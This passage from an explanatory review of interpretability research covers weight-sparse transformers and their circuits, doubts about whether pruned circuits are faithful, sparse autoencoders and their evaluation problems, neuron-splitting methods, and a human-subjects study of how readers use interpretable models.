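After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same share of weights in every matrix, including the one that turns tokens into activations. Training still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a removed connection can return if its update is large enough. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models it ends at about 1 in 1,000.

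The models also keep only the largest quarter of activations at various points in each layer, a much weaker limit than the Sparse Transformer's 8 active units out of 8,192. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the tradeoff between performance and circuit size.

One part of the model stays dense, a table that raises or lowers the score of each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights do not need to store common pairs. Gao and colleagues consider this harmless because the table is easy to interpret.

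### How the circuits are found and measured

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. The parts are *nodes*: MLP units, the individual numbers that attention computes, and the places where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. The search works like this:

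1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training text.
2. Leave the weights fixed and train the switches to lower the error on the task plus a penalty for each node that is on.
3. Find the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
4. Count the *edges*, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. The main interpretability score is the geometric mean of this count over the 20 tasks.

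Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Switching off only the circuit's nodes severely damaged the sparse model's performance, so those nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

The factor of 16 is partly a direct result of sparsity. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, whereas a sparse model has only the few whose weights are nonzero after training. A sparse circuit can therefore have fewer edges even when it has as many nodes. Fewer edges still make the computation easier to trace.

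### Two circuits in detail

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on attention, which compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token and copies *values* from the tokens that match best. Gao and colleagues describe the mechanism in these steps:

1. The first MLP reads the opening quote. One of its units is positive for either kind of quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
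2. In a later layer, the first unit supplies the key and the second supplies the value.
3. The query at the last token is roughly constant, so attention goes to whichever earlier token has the quote key.
4. Attention copies the positive or negative value to the last token, where it favours the matching closing quote.

The second unit stores two features as an opposite pair, like the two-unit code in the four-feature example. It is easy to read because a string opens with only one kind of quote, but a researcher has to look at both its positive and negative values. One node in the attention layer keeps its meaning even on ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked this node as a good example and say that not all nodes are as easy to interpret.

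They also checked the claim about the query. Fixing the query at a constant raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. The constant therefore accounts for most of what the query does.

A second circuit tracks how deeply nested a list is. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head outputs a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. The same number of open brackets gives a lower average in a longer text, so two open brackets give 0.1 among 20 tokens but 0.01 among 200. This led to a testable prediction that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and it did. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite error, making the model treat a flat list as nested.

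These errors occurred in the full model, with nothing switched off, so the explanation captures something the model does. Lengthening the list also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

Researchers studied three circuits by hand. Each took about a day of one researcher's work to understand, even though they had chosen tasks that looked simple. They had to remove parts of the bracket circuit that seemed redundant, and rescale others to compensate, to reduce it to 7 nodes and 4 edges. They only partly understood the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

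### Sparsity, size and cost

Sparsity and size affect the models in different ways. Here "total size" counts all the weights, including those that are zero:

| Change | Loss on ordinary code | Size of circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

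The second row is the most relevant to limiting dimensions. Suppose a matrix joins 1,000 units to 1,000 others with 10,000 nonzero weights, so that each unit has ten inputs on average. Doubling the number of units on both sides without adding connections reduces the average to five. There are also four times as many possible positions for each weight, which helps explain why the wider model can perform better. The network became easier to interpret when it had more dimensions, as in the experiments that split units while keeping the number of connections fixed.

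Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because the fastest circuits on a modern AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros don't reduce the work. On Nvidia's H100, the rest of the chip computes at about one sixteenth of the speed of those circuits. Another reason is that many units become inactive during training.

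Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They think this kind of sparse training is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives two ways forward: finding more efficient training methods and extracting sparse circuits from existing models.

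Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect.

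Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite the dense model's own weights by approximating each weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Each unit resembles a rank-1 adapter, except that its read and write directions are sparse and there are many such units.

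They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and briefly retrained the nonzero values. The result had a loss of 3.44 after 20.6 million tokens. A model trained to be weight-sparse from the start, with about the same number of nonzero weights, needed 2.9 billion tokens to reach 3.45. (This doesn't count the text that went into training GPT-2 originally.)

Yan and colleagues also split one matrix exactly into dense factors, as singular value decomposition does, and found that circuits made from these factors needed more connections. This is hard to avoid, since each unit in such a factorisation has up to 3,840 connections in GPT-2 Small. The result still illustrates why listing a matrix's main directions is not enough to give a readable circuit.

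On two of four tasks, Yan and colleagues found that the circuits from the model trained to be sparse were about as good as those from the rewritten GPT-2. On the other two, removing the sparse model's circuit barely reduced its performance or even improved it, so the circuit can't have been necessary. These results don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because Yan and colleagues didn't limit the number of active units, left a much higher share of weights nonzero, and ranked nodes by their estimated effect instead of training switches. Gao and colleagues had found that trained switches give far smaller circuits than this kind of ranking.

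### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

Trained switches can leave a circuit that behaves differently from the full model. Suppose three nodes add 3, −2 and −1 to the score for some word. Their effects cancel, so the model has no particular tendency to write it. Switching off the second and third nodes leaves a "circuit" that strongly favours the word. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search that rewards only good answers and small size may well find combinations like this.

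In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer models on simple stories and repeated the main comparison of circuit sizes in sparse and dense models, counting nodes instead of edges. For two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. For the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The advantage of weight sparsity is therefore not just a result of counting edges.

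The circuits also looked interpretable, but four tests gave reasons to doubt that they matched the full model.

The first was a nonsense task. The prompts were ordinary, such as "when leo went to the woods", where a sensible next word would be "he", but Drori looked for circuits that predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few for a task that training would not have taught the model.

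The second test compared attention in the full model and the pruned circuit. When the full model predicts a pronoun, one attention head focuses strongly on the name. In the circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over the whole prompt, because pruning removed all the nodes that direct it. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Studying the circuit alone would therefore not reveal that this head focuses on the name in the full model.

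Drori also found nodes whose role changed after pruning. In a circuit for recognising questions, one node's activation was negative on questions and about zero otherwise, so "question detector" would have been an accurate label. That label would have been wrong for the full model, where the node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't show whether the sentence was a question.

The last test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model got 89% of these prompts right and 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss.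 Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts because they used the second name instead. These circuits could not be identified from their size or their loss on the original prompts.

LayerNorm explains part of the problem, because it can restore weak signals, as it did in the SoLU models. Pruning shrinks the activations, so the last LayerNorm scales them up by a larger factor. A few nodes that contributed little in the full model can therefore determine the circuit's answer. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

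Drori's circuits may have been less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average. Drori chose zero because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though with circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching pronouns. Drori's models were also smaller and trained on different text. Drori's tests therefore don't show that the quote or bracket circuits are wrong. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is a good idea.

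Gao and colleagues seem largely to agree. The first comment on Drori's post probably came from one of them, because it compares the results with "our experiments". The commenter calls the evidence that nodes and attention patterns behave differently after pruning "very crisp" and disputes none of the four findings, but is surprised that setting nodes to zero gave smaller circuits, because the commenter's team had generally found the opposite. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged in the original paper that their circuits fail a stricter test called *causal scrubbing*, which checks whether a circuit still works when the activation of each supposedly irrelevant node is replaced with values it takes on other texts.

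Another commenter, who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler components, had seen similar problems and suggested a different remedy. After a researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an opponent switches some of the others back on to try to make the circuit fail. In the example of 3, −2 and −1, the opponent would restore the two negative nodes and the circuit would fail. The opponent's choices must be restricted, because with complete freedom it could also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

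### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also study a weight-sparse model without extracting circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write short rules describing those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. A rule counts as good if it restores at least 75% of the lost performance, its opposite restores at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

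These are the shares of nonzero MLP weights that had a good rule, first on the text used to write it and then reliably across ten new samples:

| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse (Python) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse (stories) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense (stories) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (mixed text) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's share is about six times the dense model's. The first column gives a much less accurate picture, because most of the dense models' rules failed on new text.

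The gap arises partly because a single weight in a dense model rarely has much effect, so there is little to explain and the measurement is noisy. This makes the weights hard to interpret, but the dense model's features aren't necessarily more mixed.

Individual weights can also give more detail than a label for a whole unit. One unit in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights divide the numbers into groups, such as those with one, two or three digits.

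Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The rules cover only the current token and its neighbours, so a weight whose importance depends on meaning, or on whether the text is inside a string, would fail the test even if it had a simple explanation. A rule for when a weight matters also does not explain what the weight does.

### What circuit size measures

Circuit size measures how few parts of a model can do a task when everything else is held at fixed values. A small circuit gives researchers a hypothesis simple enough to check, but it doesn't show that the full model works the same way. Minimizing circuit size can make the circuit match the full model less closely, as Drori's decision to set deleted nodes to zero probably did.

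The result also depends on how the deletion is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* re-examined three published circuits in ordinary models and found two of them much less faithful than reported when the method was more precise.

A small circuit doesn't necessarily have simple nodes. Gao and colleagues tested this by allowing each node in a circuit only two values, "off" and "on". A node that still works under this restriction is easier to explain, because one doesn't have to account for how strongly it is active. Among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights had larger circuits, but their nodes generally worked better with only two values. The results were noisy, but they suggest that reducing the number of nonzero weights can make circuits smaller and their nodes less simple.

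The best evidence for the bracket-counting circuit is that it predicted mistakes the full model would make on lists it had not been tested on. A much larger circuit could pass that kind of test, and many of Drori's small circuits failed it.

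## Sparse dictionaries fitted to trained models

All the limits described so far change how researchers train or fine-tune a model. Most models in use were trained without such limits, and retraining them would be very expensive. Researchers usually leave the model unchanged and translate its activations into a code that is easier to read. The most popular tool for this, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), uses far more dimensions than the layer it describes.

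### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate network with one wide hidden layer. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and computes

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The entries of a are the latents, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. As in TopKLoRA, each latent has a read direction (a row of W_enc) and a write direction (a column of W_dec). The b terms are constants that training adjusts, and the function σ sets most latents to zero. In the simplest version σ is a ReLU, and training minimises

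‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the latents. Without the penalty, a wide SAE could copy x using a dense code. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the TopK version, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest latents. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

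An SAE can be much wider than the layer it is fitted to. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fitted SAEs with 73,728 latents to a layer of Gemma 2 2B that has 2,304 numbers per token. In their main comparison, about 160 latents were active per token. The SAE has 32 times as many units to label as the layer, but about a fourteenth as many are nonzero on any one token. Fitting an SAE doesn't change the model, so the effective rank of the model's activations stays the same.

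The four-feature example shows why the extra units help. Two units stored the features as the opposite pairs (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). An SAE with four latents can use these vectors as its read and write directions. The input (1,0) then activates only the first latent, (−1,0) only the second, and so on, which restores the one-hot code. If the pairs are rotated by 45 degrees, rotating the SAE's directions to match gives the same code. An SAE can therefore undo both superposition and rotation, whereas a method that returns only two directions can't separate four features.

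### Methods that add no dimensions

If a model's features don't outnumber its dimensions and are only rotated away from the units, a better choice of axes should be enough. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested this possibility. Their baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. (In the four-feature example it would be no help, because the activations vary equally in every direction.)

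The local interaction basis (LIB) method starts with the principal components of a layer's activations, drops those with almost no variance and rescales the rest. It then measures how much a small change in each direction affects the next layer, rotates the axes to line up with the directions that affect it most, and drops those that have no effect. LIB never produces more directions than the layer has dimensions.

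The researchers tested LIB on small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks usually solve this task by turning the numbers into waves of a few frequencies, so a direction counts as monosemantic if a single wave explains most of its variation. The researchers checked the ten most important directions in each of three layers of five networks. With the threshold set at 90% of the variation, 74 of LIB's 150 directions were monosemantic, compared with 68 of the principal components. LIB's lead came entirely from one network, and in the other four it had 61 monosemantic directions to the principal components' 63.

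LIB was better than principal component analysis at leaving out directions that the network didn't use. Across the five networks, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant principal components but only three irrelevant LIB directions. So LIB produced fewer directions, but they were no easier to interpret.

The results for GPT-2 small were similar. The first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text, but a random selection of the others wasn't particularly interpretable, and neither were the principal components. SAE features seemed more interpretable to Bushnaq and colleagues. One would expect this if language models have more features than dimensions, but LIB may also have picked the wrong axes.

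### Wider dictionaries

If extra latents help, a wider dictionary should be more monosemantic than a narrow one. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, using texts or words that people had sorted into categories. For each unit, they measured how much the distribution of its activations differed between categories. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. These are the averages over all units:

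| Categories | Original units | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

They also listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each category. For parts of speech, all four categories shared about 38% of the listed units in the original model, compared with about 18% in the narrower SAE. The wider SAE had the least sharing on every dataset.

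Replacing the original units with SAE latents improved the score much more than quadrupling the SAE's width did. Even the smaller gain may not come from width alone, because the wider SAE also had fewer active latents per token (93 instead of 116). Fereidouni and colleagues give a perfect score of 1 to any unit whose activations all fall in one category. A latent that was active only once would therefore get a 1, and wider SAEs probably have more latents that are rarely active. The categories are also broad, so a latent that mixed tennis with boxing could still look specific to sports news.

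They also tested control by trying to make the model lose one category while leaving the others intact. When they suppressed activations in proportion to how typical they were of the category, SAE latents worked better than the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the relevant activations to zero, the latents worked better in only 19 of 40. The latents allowed more precise edits only when the method took their remaining overlap into account.

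### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that an SAE mixes features if too few of its latents can be active at once. Their smallest example has two features with perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when present. The first appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input.

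Suppose each latent points along one feature. On inputs with both features, the SAE has to leave one out. Now turn the first latent partway towards the second feature, so that it points along 0.6 of the first plus 0.4 of the second. The squared errors are:

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents | First latent mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both features | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
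| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong on most inputs, but it avoids the large error when both features are present. Training to minimise error therefore favours the mixed latent.

This calculation keeps the second latent fixed. If both latents can change, the error can fall to zero. The first latent then points along the first feature and is active when that feature appears alone, while the second points halfway between the two features and is active when both appear. The SAE reconstructs every input perfectly with one active latent, but the first latent is inactive on half of the inputs that contain the first feature.

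Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for a simplified SAE without bias terms. If an input contains more features than the number of latents the SAE can use, adding a small amount ε of a left-out feature to an active latent reduces the error on that input in proportion to ε. The extra error on other inputs grows only with ε², so some mixing always lowers the total error.

They confirmed the effect by training SAEs on synthetic data with five features, two of them present on average. An SAE that was allowed two active latents learned the features exactly. They started another SAE at this correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average, and it moved away from the solution. The latents for four of the features picked up some of the fifth, with which they were correlated. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount. There was no mixing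 without correlation, although the proof doesn't require the features to be correlated. This is presumably because the trained SAEs had bias terms, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature.

In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, allowing 18 active latents also caused some mixing but left many latents correct. Allowing only five affected every latent. The SAE trained with that limit had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at the same number of active latents, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

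The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows how many features are active in them. In the layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied, SAEs were best at detecting labelled properties of text when roughly 200 latents were active. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. If roughly 200 is also best for the layer that Fereidouni and colleagues used, both of the SAEs they compared are too sparse.

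In these results, reducing the active count helps only until it reaches the number of features present. Below that, the code looks simpler but its latents become harder to interpret. An SAE can also have too few latents. In the same synthetic tests, an SAE with 25 latents for 50 features mixed the missing features into its latents even at the best active count.

### Absorption and splitting

The perfect reconstruction in the two-feature example is a case of feature absorption, which can occur whenever one feature implies another. Suppose an SAE has one latent for animals and another for dogs. A text about a dog should activate both, but the SAE can instead add the animal direction to the dog latent's write direction and keep the animal latent off. If the two features are perpendicular and have strength 1, and write directions have length 1, this reduces the L1 total on dog texts from 2 to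 about 1.41 and the number of active latents from two to one.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that reconstruction stays perfect at every degree of absorption, while the sparsity penalty falls as absorption increases. Training for sparsity therefore favours absorption even when the SAE has enough latents. A researcher who used the animal latent to find texts about animals would miss those about dogs. An automated score might not reveal the problem, since a random sample of inactive texts would contain few about dogs.

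*Feature splitting* is less clearly an error. A narrow SAE may have one latent for dogs where a wider one has separate latents for terriers, poodles and guide dogs. Each of these may be easier to describe, so splitting can raise an SAE's average score. But to find out whether the model is representing a dog, someone now has to find and combine several latents.

Splitting also can't separate every mixture. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of points in activation space. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several latents are all active is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the activations for dogs lie in the middle of those for other animals, any such region that covers all the other animals will also cover the dogs, no matter how many latents are added.

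### SAEs fitted to random networks

Much of the evidence that SAE latents are readable comes from automated interpretability scores. A simple way to check these scores is to apply the same procedure to an untrained network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted TopK SAEs to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. The judge then saw texts with some tokens marked and had to say whether those tokens activated the latent.

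In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which suggests that the high scores depend on each token having a consistent starting vector. Even a random network gives the word "dog" such a vector, and later layers preserve some of that information. An SAE can then find an easily described latent for "dog", even though the network has learned nothing about dogs.

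To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it didn't increase, and the latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Trained and random networks therefore differ in a way that the score doesn't capture.

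There is also evidence that training sometimes affects the scores. In the smaller Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear gap, and SAEs fitted to chess-playing models extracted much more meaningful structure when the models were trained. Heap and colleagues point out that individual words are rare and meaningful, so even a random network receives input that is easy to divide into describable parts. This may not be true of the input to a chess model.

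### SAEs with random parts

To test SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues fitted them to a trained language model but prevented parts of them from learning. They fixed the write directions in one version, and the read directions in another, at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each write direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

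The soft-frozen version had an average automated score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The table gives the results of other tests for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. Detection measures how well a single latent identifies a labelled property, and editing measures how well changing latents alters one fact without affecting others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
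|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen write directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random write directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random read directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The detection result is partly due to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 latents will match a property by chance. A wider SAE has more latents that could match by chance, which complicates claims that wider SAEs are better.

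The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that almost no latent could align closely with a given feature under this limit. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with any one feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could also change the read directions freely. These determine when a latent is active, which is what the automated score tests.

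Fixing the read directions at random is a harder test of the automated score, which partly passed it. Only about 30% of the latents with fixed directions scored above 0.7, far fewer than one would expect from an SAE that averages 0.90. That is still many describable latents for random directions, but it doesn't suggest that the score is meaningless.

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they describe the constrained SAEs as matching fully trained ones. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 detection comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not as a rejection of SAEs.

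They also tested whether SAEs recover known features. They built activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct values for both the total number of features and the number active at once. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

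### When the top examples mislead

Inspecting latents by hand can mislead people too, particularly if they look only at the strongest activations. Some latents in the constrained SAEs appeared to represent abstract ideas, such as kindness or future deadlines.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe one LIB direction in GPT-2 small whose top examples were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card. The other top examples included surnames beginning with H, and the lowest values mostly came from the token "cos". None of these patterns explained the texts with intermediate values, so "Hawk" would be a poor description of the direction even though it fits most of the top examples. The researchers suggest testing a description on new texts written for that purpose and looking at more of the intermediate values.

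### What a high score can support

A high automated score therefore doesn't show that the model learned the feature or that the unit's direction is correct. The other tests in *SAEBench* (2025), which include detection, editing and absorption, cover more of what matters. But the detection and editing results above show that these tests also need random baselines.

The Sparse Transformer's lead over dense models is still good evidence that its units are easier to describe, but Ward and colleagues' result is harder to judge. Their SAE latents were rated monosemantic much more often than the adapter activations, but without an SAE fitted to random adapters, it is unclear how much of that difference reflects what the adapters learned. New claims of this kind could include such a baseline, which would be especially useful when the dictionaries differ in width, because width alone can affect the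 scores.

### Splitting neurons after training

SAEs also lose information, because their reconstructions are only approximate. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoid this by dividing a neuron into subunits that add up exactly to the original. The method works like this:

1. Find the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each of these inputs, multiply every incoming activation by its weight to see how much it contributed.
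3. Group inputs with similar patterns of contributions.
4. Create a subunit for each group. Give it the weights that matter mainly to that group, and divide the remaining weights equally.

Suppose a neuron in an image model computes 2 × fur + 3 × strings + 1 × brightness and responds to both dogs and violins. DUNE could split it into a dog subunit, 2 × fur + 0.5 × brightness, and a violin subunit, 3 × strings + 0.5 × brightness. The two subunits always sum to the neuron's original value, so the model's outputs don't change. The split works only if dogs and violins activate the neuron through different inputs, so it fails if the previous layer has already mixed them.

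Kong and colleagues also divided a unit's incoming connections among copies, but then trained the network further. DUNE needs no further training and no labels.

The table compares the methods on the image model DINOv2. Coherence measures how similar a unit's top images are. Prediction measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation on all test images, including those with weak activations. Accuracy is the model's accuracy when it uses the method's reconstruction.

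| Method | Size relative to the layer | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 1 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Principal components | 0.25 | 33.0 | 14.5 | 81.8% |
| TopK SAE | 8 | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| Best SAE for coherence | 8 | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 8 | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The principal components, a quarter as many as the layer's original neurons, were slightly less coherent than those neurons but somewhat easier to predict. The TopK SAE and DUNE, which used eight times as many units as the layer, did much better on both measures. DUNE's method favors high coherence because it forms subunits by grouping a neuron's top inputs, so its prediction score is stronger evidence, though its lead over the best SAE on prediction is small.

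DUNE's subunits are dense and can be negative, so it increases the width without reducing the number of active units. In this experiment, units became more monosemantic without any limit on activity. The drawback is that thousands of subunits can be nonzero on a single image. Different neurons may also produce subunits for the same concept, and removing the duplicates would make the result inexact. Bağcı and colleagues still used the subunits to remove an object, such as a cake, from a model's image captions. Their edits preserved more of the other objects than SAE-based edits did.

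A researcher can also leave polysemantic units as they are and describe them more fully. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active for both tigers and cars, while other latents are also active for tigers. A researcher can record both concepts for the first latent and use a second latent to tell them apart. A thousand latents form 499,500 pairs, so combinations allow many more distinctions without a wider dictionary. However, someone still has to find the pairs that correspond to useful concepts.

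## Experiments with human readers

Most of the interpretability scores so far came from language models, or from researchers judging networks they had built. The main exceptions are the odd-one-out studies, in which people named dimensions and placed new objects on them. Interpretability is meant to help people, who, unlike an automated judge, get bored and can keep only a few things in mind at once.

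Experiments with human readers test two properties of explanations that are easy to confuse. An explanation is *short* if it says the decision depends on only a few features, and it has *clear parts* if a reader can tell what each feature represents. "The price depends on floor area and the number of bathrooms" is short and has clear parts. "The score depends on units 212 and 3,071" is just as short, but it is useless if each unit responds to 150 different things. An explanation that lists 40 household objects has clear parts but isn't short.

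### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied the length of an explanation whose parts anyone can understand. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, while others had one with eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients (the "clear" versions) and half saw only its predictions (the "black boxes"). Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

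The clear two-feature model was the easiest to predict. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed the model's output before seeing it. The test statistic implies that the average error in the clear two-feature group was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than in the other three groups. The difference was about 1.0 standard deviations when 750 new people did the same task with prices scaled down to typical US levels. Both times, the clear eight-feature model was harder to predict than the black boxes, so seeing eight coefficients apparently made people's predictions less accurate than seeing none.

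Being able to predict the model didn't make people use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done best by copying it. People with the clear two-feature model strayed from its predictions about as much as people with the eight-feature black box did, in an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. They reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference wasn't significant in the second experiment.

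A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured trust by how far they moved from their own first estimate towards the model's:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. Again, the weights did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

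Both models add $350,000 per bathroom, so they greatly overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The number of features didn't seem to have much effect.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people had made their own estimates before they saw the model. A fourth experiment tested the distraction explanation on 800 people, all with the two-feature model. Again, seeing the coefficients made people correct the errors less, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. When people were shown a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant.

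A short, visible explanation improved one of the three outcomes, but the participants were laypeople doing a brief online task. The researchers, by contrast, used the coefficients to work out in advance which apartments the model would misprice, which is closer to what someone auditing a neural network would do.

### Which additions slow readers down

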